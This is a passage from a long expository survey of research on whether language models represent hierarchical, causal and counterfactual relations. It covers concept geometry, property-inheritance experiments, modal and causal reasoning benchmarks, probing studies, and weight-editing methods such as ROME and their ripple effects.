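Park and colleagues ran controls that address part of this objection. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, a category's vector no longer picked out the words they had left out when estimating it. Shuffling also changed the angles, as long as they chose the words for each category and its subcategories independently. The cosine then fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vocabulary but stayed near 0 for the real one. The right angles alone are therefore weak evidence, but Gemma does group words by category, and the grouping extends to the words left out of the estimate.

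Nava and Wyart (2026) explain this grouping in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They start from how often two words occur near each other, compared with what chance would produce:

*M* = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / [½(*p*₁₂ + *p*₁*p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the frequencies of the two words and *p*₁₂ is how often they occur together. If they occur together as often as chance predicts, *M* is 0. If they do so three times as often, *M* is 1. Nava and Wyart found that *M* falls by roughly 70% with each step that separates two words in the WordNet hierarchy.

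Nava and Wyart proved from this pattern alone that the main axes of the word vectors must split the hierarchy from the top down. The first axis doesn't separate the branches, but the next separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The proof applies to word2vec, an older and much simpler method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence, but Gemma's vectors also matched the prediction much better than shuffled ones did. Nava and Wyart also built vectors from the fitted curve, without any language model, and these had the same near-right angles between categories and subcategories.

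So the geometry doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies, though a model could still use the geometry. To draw the right inferences, a model needs to know which of two concepts is more general, as well as how close they are. For example, robins are two steps away from both animals and sparrows in the hierarchy, through birds in each case. Robins must have any property that all animals have, but they may lack one that all sparrows have.

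Park and colleagues studied only the last layer, and only categories whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends this work to the middle layers and to named individuals, such as Babe Ruth in the category of baseball players. According to Nava and Wyart, it found that a linear map can predict the activation for a general concept from the activation for a more specific one. In this respect, "is a kind of" looks much like the relations that Hernandez and colleagues studied.

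### What robins inherit from birds

If someone learns that birds have a certain hormone, they will probably infer that robins have it too. Psychologists call this property inheritance. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people are more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, even when they agree that penguins are birds. He suggested that people might just be judging how similar the two categories are, rather than using their knowledge that one belongs to the other.

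In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested both explanations on four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For example, they told a model that birds "are daxable" and asked whether robins are daxable. Because "daxable" is a made-up word, the model could not have learned the answer from its training text. This is an important advantage over the experiments on capitals and instruments, where the model could have stored every answer.

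The researchers used 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. They chose half of the non-members to be similar to the category and half to be dissimilar. A non-member can be more similar to a category than a member is. For example, by a measure based on people's judgements about objects, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

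The models answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly. They also usually answered no when the property changed halfway, as in "birds are daxable, so robins have feps". But they were more likely to answer yes when the two things were more similar. The correlation was about 0.6 to 0.7 when similarity was measured using people's judgements.

Next, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a part of the activation that records whether the second thing is a kind of the first. If such a part exists, copying it from a prompt about fruit and apples into a prompt about birds and sofas should make the model answer that sofas are daxable. They found the best candidate at the end of the second noun, in the middle layers. Swapping it produced the expected answer 80% to 90% of the time. The search did worse when they trained it to make the models produce two irrelevant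 words instead of "yes" and "no", which suggests that the original search had found something the models use.

The researchers then tested the same swaps on only the hardest pairs, which were members dissimilar to their category (like penguins) and non-members similar to it (like bees). When similarity was measured by people's judgements, the success rate fell from 80–85% to 63–67%. Since the only possible answers are yes and no, a swap that did nothing would succeed about half the time. The drop was much smaller when similarity was measured by how words are used in text. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category membership and similarity are entangled in the models, so the part they found doesn't record only what is a kind of what.

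These results are the best evidence so far that a language model can apply a relation between everyday concepts to a new case. The models probably store the fact that robins are birds, but they have to combine it with a new fact about birds. Two further tests would strengthen the evidence. The first would ask questions that go from a member to its category, such as from robins to birds. All the questions so far went from a category to a possible member, so a model that treated "is a kind of" as working in both directions would have done just as well. The second would check whether the part that Rodriguez and colleagues found holds the relation or only the two concepts, as happened with "dog" and "mammal" in the earlier experiment on entailment.

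### Penguins and other exceptions

Hesitating to say that penguins are daxable does not amount to treating them as an exception, at least in the sense that matters for lawlike relations. A defeater blocks some inferences and leaves others intact. Penguins can't fly, but they have feathers and lay eggs like other birds, so someone who understands this will withdraw the inference about flying and keep the one about feathers. A model that relies on similarity will instead be a little less sure about penguins whatever the property is.

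The experiment with "daxable" can't distinguish these two responses, because nothing about the word indicates whether penguins should be an exception. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that people take the kind of property into account. Bears and whales are likely to share an anatomical feature because both are mammals, but tigers and eagles are more likely to share a way of hunting.

Asking about real properties wouldn't settle the matter either, since a model has read many times that penguins can't fly and may have stored that fact as another pair. A better test would use a made-up ability and explain just enough about it. Suppose a prompt states that birds can glorp, and that glorping is a way of turning in mid-air. A model that understands the inference should conclude that pelicans can glorp, but that penguins and a robin with a broken wing can't. If the prompt instead states that a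 glorp is a layer of the feathers, the model should conclude that all three have one. No training text lists exceptions to "birds can glorp", so the model would have to recognise the defeaters by itself, as people do with Gresham's law.

If a model passed, a researcher could use the same kind of swap to look for the mechanism. Replacing the part of the activation that represents being able to fly should change the model's answer about glorping in mid-air but not its answer about feathers. If a single similarity score produced both answers, they would change together.

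### From Dallas to Austin

Property inheritance takes two steps, from robins to birds and from birds to the property. Ordinary facts can be chained in the same way. A model could correctly complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It could also get the right answer by going straight from Dallas to Austin, because the two names often occur together.

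Researchers can tell these possibilities apart with an interchange intervention on the middle step. They look for the part of the activation that represents Texas and replace it with the matching part, representing California, from a prompt about Oakland. If the model works in two steps, it should now answer "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. If it relies on a direct association, it should still answer "Austin". A model may also do both at once, as Claude 3.5 did when it added 36 and 59, in which case the swap would make "Austin" less likely but might not change the answer.

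An output of "Sacramento" would not be conclusive by itself, because the inserted activation might already contain that answer. A researcher can check this by inserting the same activation into a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the activation represents California, the model should output "Los Angeles". If the activation only carries the name of the capital, the model might output "Sacramento" again or still name a city in Texas.

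A model that passed both tests would have a relation that covers more than the pairs it has stored. The relation links a city to the capital of whichever state the city is in, and it would still hold if Dallas were in Oklahoma. The tests would not show the same about the step from Texas to Austin, because a stored list of the fifty states and their capitals would be enough for that step. If a text placed an invented town in Texas and the model named Austin as the town's state capital, the model would be handling a new case, but it could only have taken the answer from the list.

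## Do language models track what would be true if things were different?

If Dallas were in Oklahoma, the capital of its state would be Oklahoma City. To work this out, a model has to set aside one stored fact, that Dallas is in Texas, and keep another, that Oklahoma City is the capital of Oklahoma. This is counterfactual reasoning, which is one kind of modal reasoning, or reasoning about what must, might or can't be the case. According to the Kant-Sellars thesis, anyone who can describe things already has a practical grasp of modal reasoning. But a language model might get many descriptions right, and even many counterfactuals, by repeating what people have written.

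### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models repeat causal claims found in their training text. For example, people can learn that air gets colder with altitude by measuring temperatures at many heights or by reading it in an encyclopedia, but a language model learns it only from text. The model may then answer questions about altitude correctly, but it also picks up false causal claims from other texts.

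The argument starts from a theorem in causal inference that observations don't determine what an intervention would do unless one adds assumptions about what causes what. Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with a correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of winning many prizes. Poor countries do neither.

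Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate win many prizes, compared with a quarter of all countries. If every country started eating a lot of chocolate, the share winning many prizes would stay at a quarter, because only wealth affects prizes. But someone who saw only the figures for chocolate and prizes couldn't rule out that chocolate causes the prizes, in which case the share would rise to half.

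Text offers a way around the theorem, because people write down what causes what. Anyone who reads that wealth explains both the chocolate and the prizes can work out the right answer without an experiment. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because its training text contained the causal fact and repeating that fact reduced the training error.

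To prove the conjecture, they would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training text and show that these facts are the answers with the lowest training error. They consider both steps infeasible in practice, so they only tested how often models answer causal questions correctly. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions about chains such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but an earlier version of the work was already online and may have been in its training data.

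GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things, such as "quab" and "blaong". Because these things are invented, GPT-4 can't have been repeating facts about what they cause. Even if it learned from text that causes form chains, it learned a pattern that covers new cases, which is more than "parrot" suggests.

The conjecture would be false if a model correctly answered counterfactual questions about causal systems when no training text contained the answers. The evidence would be stronger if researchers also found a causal model inside the network and could change the answers by changing that model. A single correct answer won't settle the question, because Zečević and colleagues count a system as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right causal answer, wherever it got the fact. The relevant evidence is how far the correct answers extend beyond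 the training text.

### "Must", "might" and "probably"

Some inferences about possibility require no knowledge of the world. Suppose the keys must be somewhere in a house with two floors. It would be invalid to infer that one of the claims "they must be upstairs" and "they must be downstairs" is true, because the keys might be on either floor. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) tested 29 models on inferences of this kind, and nearly all of them accepted this invalid one. On the inferences whose validity is uncontroversial, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5% when it answered immediately, compared with 50% for guessing.

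Some of the answers were inconsistent. The GPT-4 models said that "Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden" and "It isn't the case that Fido must be in the garden" together imply that Fido is inside. This inference seems invalid, because someone who has no idea where Fido is could accept both premises. When the second premise was instead "Fido might not be in the garden", the models said that the conclusion doesn't follow. But they also accepted that "might not" implies "not must", so if they accept the first inference, they should accept the second too.

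The models did better with defeaters. Most of them rejected the inference from "this match will light if struck" to "this match will light if soaked in water and then struck," as people do. But a model could also pass this test by rejecting every inference that adds a condition. To find an inference's range of counterfactual robustness, a researcher would also have to test harmless conditions, such as striking the match on a Tuesday.

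*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) extended this work to "probably". If Ann will probably come to a party and Bob will probably come, it doesn't follow that both probably will. If each has an independent 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is 36%. Hasan and colleagues put 14,320 questions to 29 models. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no, so a model that always says yes scores zero.

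Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. Most favoured one answer whatever the question, and rewording a negation without changing its meaning could change a model's accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. These models probably don't apply a general rule for "probably", or at least the rule doesn't determine their answers.

Most of the models Hasan and colleagues tested were open models, and the closest to OpenAI's GPT-5 was the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. They mention another study in which GPT-5's numerical probability estimates were consistent with one another. Their own results are therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

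### Premises that contradict stored facts

To answer the question about Dallas, a model must combine a false premise with stored knowledge. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on multi-step questions of this kind. The models generally struggled and often relied entirely on stored knowledge, which for the Dallas question would mean answering "Austin" whatever the premise. Simple fine-tuning didn't reliably fix this and often damaged the stored knowledge.

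*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes the difficulty to training, which mostly covers questions about how things actually are. To answer a counterfactual question, a model has to detect that the premise has changed and then work out what follows from the new one. If it outputs "Austin", it may have missed the new premise, or it may have detected it but failed to use it.

Questions about imaginary circumstances may also be harder because the documents differ in other ways, such as having longer sentences or putting the relevant facts further apart. *MemoReason* (2026) controls for this by generating real and fictitious documents from the same templates, so that they have the same structure and can be tested with the same questions. Models still did worse on the fictitious documents, so some of their success with real documents seems to come from already knowing the facts. Counterfactual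 premises should be harder still, because they contradict what a model remembers rather than just describing things it has no memory of.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by asking them for long, open-ended accounts of what would follow from a counterfactual premise. All six were far from perfect. They did consistently better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine what follows. We would expect this if models represent some lawlike relations, but they could also do better because textbooks describe those mechanisms more thoroughly than social ones.

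Stronger models have since been tested on physics problems with changed premises. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 63 problems that ask for a derivation of a published result and 43 that ask what would follow under modified theoretical conditions. Five models solved between 49% and 68% of the first kind and, without tools, between 19% and 74% of the second. The comparison is rough because the two sets may differ in difficulty, but at least one model solved most of the problems with modified conditions.

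### New problems in theoretical physics

The most impressive evidence of this kind comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which uses 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one of the problems from their own field in a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run programs, solved 49 without human help, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found that the errors were in their own solutions.

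Without web search, both models solved 46 problems. Many of the problems depend on formulas a physicist would have to look up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

However, reciting the literature would not have been enough, because contributors often changed a published calculation so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem adapts a black hole calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four-dimensional spacetime. The formulas have to change, just as Newtonian gravity would weaken with the cube of the distance if space had four dimensions instead of three. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer, while Astra got it right. A strict version of the parrot conjecture, on which a model can only repeat causal facts from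 its training text, can't explain such results.

Astra failed only one problem, in which it had to do the reverse and find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. This is closer to what Newton did with Kepler's ellipses. No other model solved the problem either. But Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question, so this single case is weak evidence about whether models can find laws in data.

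These results don't settle how the models represent physical laws, because Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, which the models reached partly by writing out equations and running programs. Astra certainly has rules it can state, and it can tell when they need adjusting. It may have a single internal mechanism for gravity in any number of dimensions, or thousands of memorised formulas and a general skill at adapting them, since either would lead to the same 49 answers.

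To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to intervene on the models' activations, which outside researchers can't do with Astra or Opus. They can do it with open-weight models, but the better of the two open-weight models in this test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved only 27 of the problems.

### A transformer trained on causal models

It is easier to study counterfactual reasoning inside a network if one knows exactly what the network has read. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, wrote a simple artificial language about causal systems and trained a 12-layer transformer on it from scratch. Each system has four variables, and earlier variables can influence later ones:

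*V*ⱼ = *U*ⱼ + *w*ⱼⱼ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ  (summing over all *i* < *j*)

Here *U*ⱼ is random noise with mean zero, *w*ⱼⱼ is a constant and *w*ᵢⱼ is the influence of *V*ᵢ on *V*ⱼ. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems. Each system has an arbitrary four-letter name.

The training text contained two kinds of string. A data string names a system, lists any variables someone has set and the values they were set to, and gives noisy values of the variables. An inference string names a system, gives one or two observations, and includes a question about what would have happened if someone had set certain variables differently, followed by the exact answer.

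Suppose *V*₂ = *U*₂ + *V*₁, where *U*₂ is noise that averages zero, and we observe *V*₁ = 1 and *V*₂ = 3. The noise must have been 2, so if *V*₁ had been −2, *V*₂ would have been −2 + 2 = 0. This counterfactual answer keeps the noise from the actual case. Someone who knew only the average effect of setting *V*₁ to −2 would have answered −2. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), a theoretical study of how transformers reason counterfactually, relates this reasoning to a transformation of the observed values. In the example, adding the change in *V*₁ (−3) to the observed value of *V*₂ (3) gives 0.

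For 1,000 of the systems, the network was trained only on data strings, so it could not have memorised any counterfactual answers about them. It had to estimate each system's weights from the noisy data and apply a procedure it had learned from inference strings about other systems.

It did this almost perfectly. On these 1,000 systems, its predictions of a variable's average value were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the overall average. The language's numbers come in steps of 0.1, so most of the answers must have been right to the nearest step. The error was nearly the same (0.017) for systems with inference strings.

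Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for each system's weights inside the network. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last letter of a system's name, and tested them on 1,000 systems left out of the probes' training. Each weight had three possible values, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the best layers, the probe for *w*₁₁ was always right, and the probes for the other nine weights were right between 50% and 77% of the time. The network's answers were much more accurate than that, so it must encode some of the weights in a form that linear probes miss, or work them out later.

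Finally, they edited the network's activations until a probe read one weight, *w*₁₂, as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers then changed to those the altered equations imply. This suggests that the network uses its representation of the system, but the evidence is a single worked example. They made the edit in layer 3, where the probe for *w*₁₂ was right only 40% of the time on new systems. The same result for many systems and weights, in a layer where the probe works well, would be more convincing.

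Even without the edit, the results on the 1,000 systems refute the claim that next-token prediction can only produce causal parrots. They don't violate the theorem about observations, because the data strings describe interventions and mark them as such. Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out that ordinary text describes interventions too. For example, Alice drinks from a bottle in Wonderland and shrinks, and later considers what would happen if she ate a cake. But ordinary text rarely describes the same system repeatedly, and it doesn't come with 58,049 other systems of the same form, each with worked answers.

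*CausalNTP* (2026) is less encouraging about ordinary next-token training. It studies text that lists noisy values of causally related variables, with causes before effects or in some other order. A causal predictor would use only a variable's direct causes to predict its value. Networks trained on either kind of text did not learn such predictors, and their predictions got worse when the order changed after training. *CausalNTP* proposes a training objective that would, in theory, fix this. Causal models can emerge from predicting text, but whether they do seems to depend a good deal on the text.

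### Impossible or merely improbable?

With a language model trained on ordinary text, nobody has a list of the correct equations, so researchers have started with the simpler question of whether the model distinguishes events that could happen from events that couldn't. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories of events. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, and chilling it with snow is improbable. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it would violate a law of nature. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable because "yesterday" isn't the kind of thing one could use.

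People recognise all four. They even distinguish the impossible from the inconceivable, although *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that they rate the likelihood of both at close to zero. A single scale of likelihood therefore can't account for their judgements.

The obvious way to test a language model is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentences, but these also depend on how common the words are and on much else. Lepori and colleagues looked at the activations instead. For each pair of categories, they took matching sentences and averaged the differences between the activations at the final full stop:

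**v** = average of [**h**(probable sentence) − **h**(impossible sentence)]

For a new pair of sentences, they calculated **v** · **h** for each sentence and classified the one with the higher value as probable.

They tested models from four families, with up to 13 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion, the directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories they could test. The directions were much less reliable in smaller models.

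The new sentences also differed from the ones Lepori and colleagues had used to find the directions. The original impossible events broke physical laws, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, while some of the new ones broke biological laws, such as being born with two wings. Other pairs contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so word choice alone couldn't distinguish them.

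The distinctions emerged in a regular order, during training and from one layer to the next. Models first separated inconceivable events from all the others, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones. The distinction between improbable and impossible events, which young children also find hard, came last.

Lepori and colleagues then used the directions to predict how people classify events. For each scenario, they fitted a simple statistical model to people's answers about the other scenarios and predicted how many would call this one possible. Some of the predictions based on Google's Gemma-2-9B were:

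| Someone is about to... | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly vary, while those from the directions follow people's answers, including their disagreement about whether staying awake for five days is possible. Nobody gave these models labels for which events are possible, so they must have learned the distinction from text.

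It's less clear whether the models distinguish events by whether a law forbids them. Lepori and colleagues compared the directions with people's ratings of many sentences. The direction between probable and improbable events matched ratings of likelihood. The direction between improbable and impossible events, which matters most for laws, correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, how easy the event is to imagine and whether the sentence makes sense. The evidence that models use these directions is also preliminary, though Lepori and colleagues report some success in steering what models write by adding the corresponding vectors to their activations.

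They suggest testing the directions on sentences that violate different physical principles. Another good test would use the mile-wide spheres of gold and uranium from the debate about laws of nature. Both are unheard of, but only the uranium one is arguably impossible. A model that separated them would be tracking more than how strange a sentence sounds. Even then, it might represent the uranium sphere as impossible without being able to predict what would happen to someone who tried to build one.

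### When the probe and the answer disagree

In a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer, the right answer to a causal question can be the opposite of the usual one. CLadder, a collection of causal questions, includes stories of this kind. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave 80 of these stories to eight older open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

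Ding and Zhang also trained a linear probe on each model's activations, using only stories that agree with common sense. On the strange stories, the probes recovered the right answer at least about 97% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did 30 to 36 percentage points worse. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the causal direction but fail to express it, a problem they call causal tongue-tie. If so, a benchmark based only on answers would underestimate what the models represent.

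They used interventions to check whether the models use this information. For 30 pairs of prompts, they measured how much swapping cause and effect changed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's next-token predictions. Erasing the direction they had found removed 96% of that difference, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. The direction therefore plays some part in the model's predictions, but it doesn't control the answer, since changing an activation's position along it moved the accuracy of the answers by at most 2.5 percentage points.

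Ding and Zhang then took 42 strange stories that the model had got wrong and replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from a matching ordinary story. The model then answered 57% of them correctly. But they made this swap in layer 27, almost at the end of the network, where the inserted activation may already have contained the other story's answer.

A more serious problem, which Ding and Zhang acknowledge, is that what they trained the probe to recover is partly confounded with the format of the question. They therefore wrote stricter items, in which one thing directly causes another, a third thing causes both, or the two merely occur together. In a larger Qwen model, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right on all of these items. This strictest control therefore supports the probe but shows no gap between probe and answer. The probe also depends on wording.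 Its accuracy averaged 67% when they trained it on one phrasing and tested it on another.

The answer format clearly affects accuracy. In one test, the smaller Qwen model was right 26% of the time when it had to answer yes or no about the strange stories, but 99% of the time when it had to choose between two arrows, one pointing from the supposed cause to the effect and the other pointing the opposite way. Ding and Zhang take this as further evidence that the model encodes the right answer but can't output it.

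But drawing the arrows is an easier test. In the smoking story, a model that ignored the premise and relied on the fact that smoking causes cancer would still draw the arrow from smoking to cancer. A test of whether the model used the premise would require it to choose between "smoking makes cancer more likely" and "smoking makes cancer less likely", and then predict what would have happened to a particular patient if they had never smoked.

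## When one fact in a model is changed, do its consequences change too?

A counterfactual premise in a prompt competes with the old fact still stored in the model. Researchers can also change the stored fact and then ask about other facts that depend on it, which applies Evans's test of revision to a language model. If a model infers a building's country from its city, changing the stored city to one in another country should also change the model's answer about the country, whereas a model that stores the city and country separately needs a second edit.

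### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Suppose a researcher alters a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Some of its other answers should change too, and the rest should stay the same:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | France | Italy |
| Which language do people speak around it? | French | Italian |
| Which river is nearby? | the Seine | the Tiber |
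| Which time zone is it in? | Central European | Central European |
| How tall is it? | 330 metres | 330 metres |
| Whose company built it? | Gustave Eiffel's | Gustave Eiffel's |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris |

Other questions have no right answer. If someone moved the tower last year, Eiffel still built it for the Paris World's Fair of 1889, but if it has always stood in Rome, he presumably didn't. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. In their example, a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which would be true if both were American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. A person who heard such a claim could ask what the speaker meant, but an edit is usually one sentence without context. A fair test therefore has to use consequences that follow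 however the change came about.

### How to edit a fact in the weights

The best-known method for editing a fact is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" to obscure the subject. Then they restored one activation at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points.

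Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. ROME treats one weight matrix in this network, **W**, as a memory. Multiplying **W** by a "key" vector **k**, which identifies the subject, produces a "value" vector **v**, which carries information about that subject.

To move the Eiffel Tower, a researcher first finds its key by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end with "Eiffel Tower" and averaging the results. She then searches for a new value, **v***, that makes "Rome" the likely continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is in". The search penalises values that change how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, she changes the matrix so that the tower's key **k*** produces the new value:

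**W**′ = **W** + (**v*** − **Wk***)(**C**⁻¹**k***)ᵀ / [(**C**⁻¹**k***)ᵀ**k***]

Here **C** summarises which keys occur in ordinary text. If we multiply both sides by **k***, the fraction cancels and **W**′**k*** = **v***. For any other key **k**, the output moves in the same direction by a fraction of that amount:

(**C**⁻¹**k***)ᵀ**k** / [(**C**⁻¹**k***)ᵀ**k***]

If this fraction is 0.1 for the Louvre, the Louvre gets a tenth of the tower's change. The matrix **C** is meant to keep such side effects small.

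The search only had to find a value that makes the word "Rome" likely, and nothing in the procedure mentions Italy. If the new value resembles what the model normally retrieves for a Roman landmark, the later layers should produce "Italy" and "Tiber" without further edits. But the value may do little besides make "Rome" likely.

By the usual standards, the method works well. In GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 99.9% of edits and 99.1% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the new one 79% of the time, compared with 83% before editing. The edits also seemed to have wider effects. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he often worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister. The forum post *But is it really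 in Rome?*, which discusses the method's limitations, reports that a model with the Eiffel Tower edit placed the tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica".

### Ripples and chains

Two groups tested such consequences systematically in 2023. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues, introduced RippleEdits, a collection of 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then answer that Prince is Nicholas's brother, that Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who was Prince), and that Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother. It should also be able to give Nicholas's profession. It should still name Tyka as Prince's sister, and its answer about who his mother is should not change.

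Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only test questions for which the model knew the relevant facts beforehand. Even so, three weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across the models they tested. Models answered at least 87% of questions correctly when the subject was given under another name. Accuracy on the other kinds of question was generally lower and varied a lot between models, methods and edits. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 27% of questions about logical consequences correctly, and only 38% of questions about facts that should have stayed the same, such as who Prince's mother was.

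*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that require a chain of two to four facts. In one example, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The right answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar. The researchers edited two facts in the model, making James Watt the creator of WALL-E and Beijing the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow. The answer should then be Beijing.

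Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the original questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it gave the new correct answer to only 7.4% of them, although for 85% of the questions it could recall every fact in the chain when asked about each one separately. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit thousands of facts, it scored 7.0%. When the researchers prompted the model to write out its reasoning, the score for ROME rose to 19.9%, half of what the unedited model scored with the same prompting.

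These models were small by today's standards, but the problem persists. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical editing methods correctly update about 63% of the facts in RippleEdits that should change, but also alter about 65% of those that should not.

### Is the relation missing, or was the edit crude?

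An edit can fail to spread to related facts because the edit was bad, even if the model does store relations between facts. Hase and colleagues list three possible causes of such a failure: the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, and the model's imitating the many people who wrote its training text rather than holding one set of beliefs. We can't tell from a low score alone which cause is responsible.

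The mistakes a model makes after an edit are one reason to suspect that the edit damages the model. If the edit had only failed to update the related facts, the model should keep giving the old answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and found that only about a fifth were old answers. In 45% of cases the model produced something like "unknown", and in the rest it named the wrong thing or wrote unrelated text. The high error rate for facts that should have stayed the same also suggests damage.

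A model may also have several copies of a fact. It could have a general way of working out a landmark's country from its city, and also store a direct link between the Eiffel Tower and France because so many texts mention them together. Editing the tower's city would leave the direct link intact. The small network that learned clock addition went through a similar stage, when it had both a general algorithm and memorised answers. If this explanation is right, edits should spread less well for famous subjects, which have more of these direct links. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-J, where ROME got 54% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The two sets also differ in which relations they cover, so fame may not fully explain the gap.

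An edit may also fail to change answers that depend on a chain of facts. To answer the question about WALL-E, the model has to identify the creator before it can look up his employer. By then, the computation may have passed the layer that contains the edited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore tests making the same edit in several layers. If more of the edit's consequences then change, the original failure was at least partly due to editing only one layer.

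Hase and colleagues tried to remove some of these uncertainties by training a small model from scratch. Its training text described 100,000 facts about an invented world, in which a person's university makes some occupations more likely than others. They then changed facts such as where someone had studied, and compared the model with an ideal reasoner that calculates exactly how probable each occupation should become. The model learned the edited facts perfectly. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time.

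This is clear evidence that the edit didn't spread, but it's less clear that it should have. The ideal reasoner infers a person's occupation from their university alone, even though the training text also states people's occupations. Someone who has often read that a woman is a film producer will normally still believe it after learning that she went to a different university. They might draw another conclusion if they instead *supposed* that she had gone there. An edit doesn't specify whether the model should treat the new fact as something learned or something supposed.

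### The reversal curse

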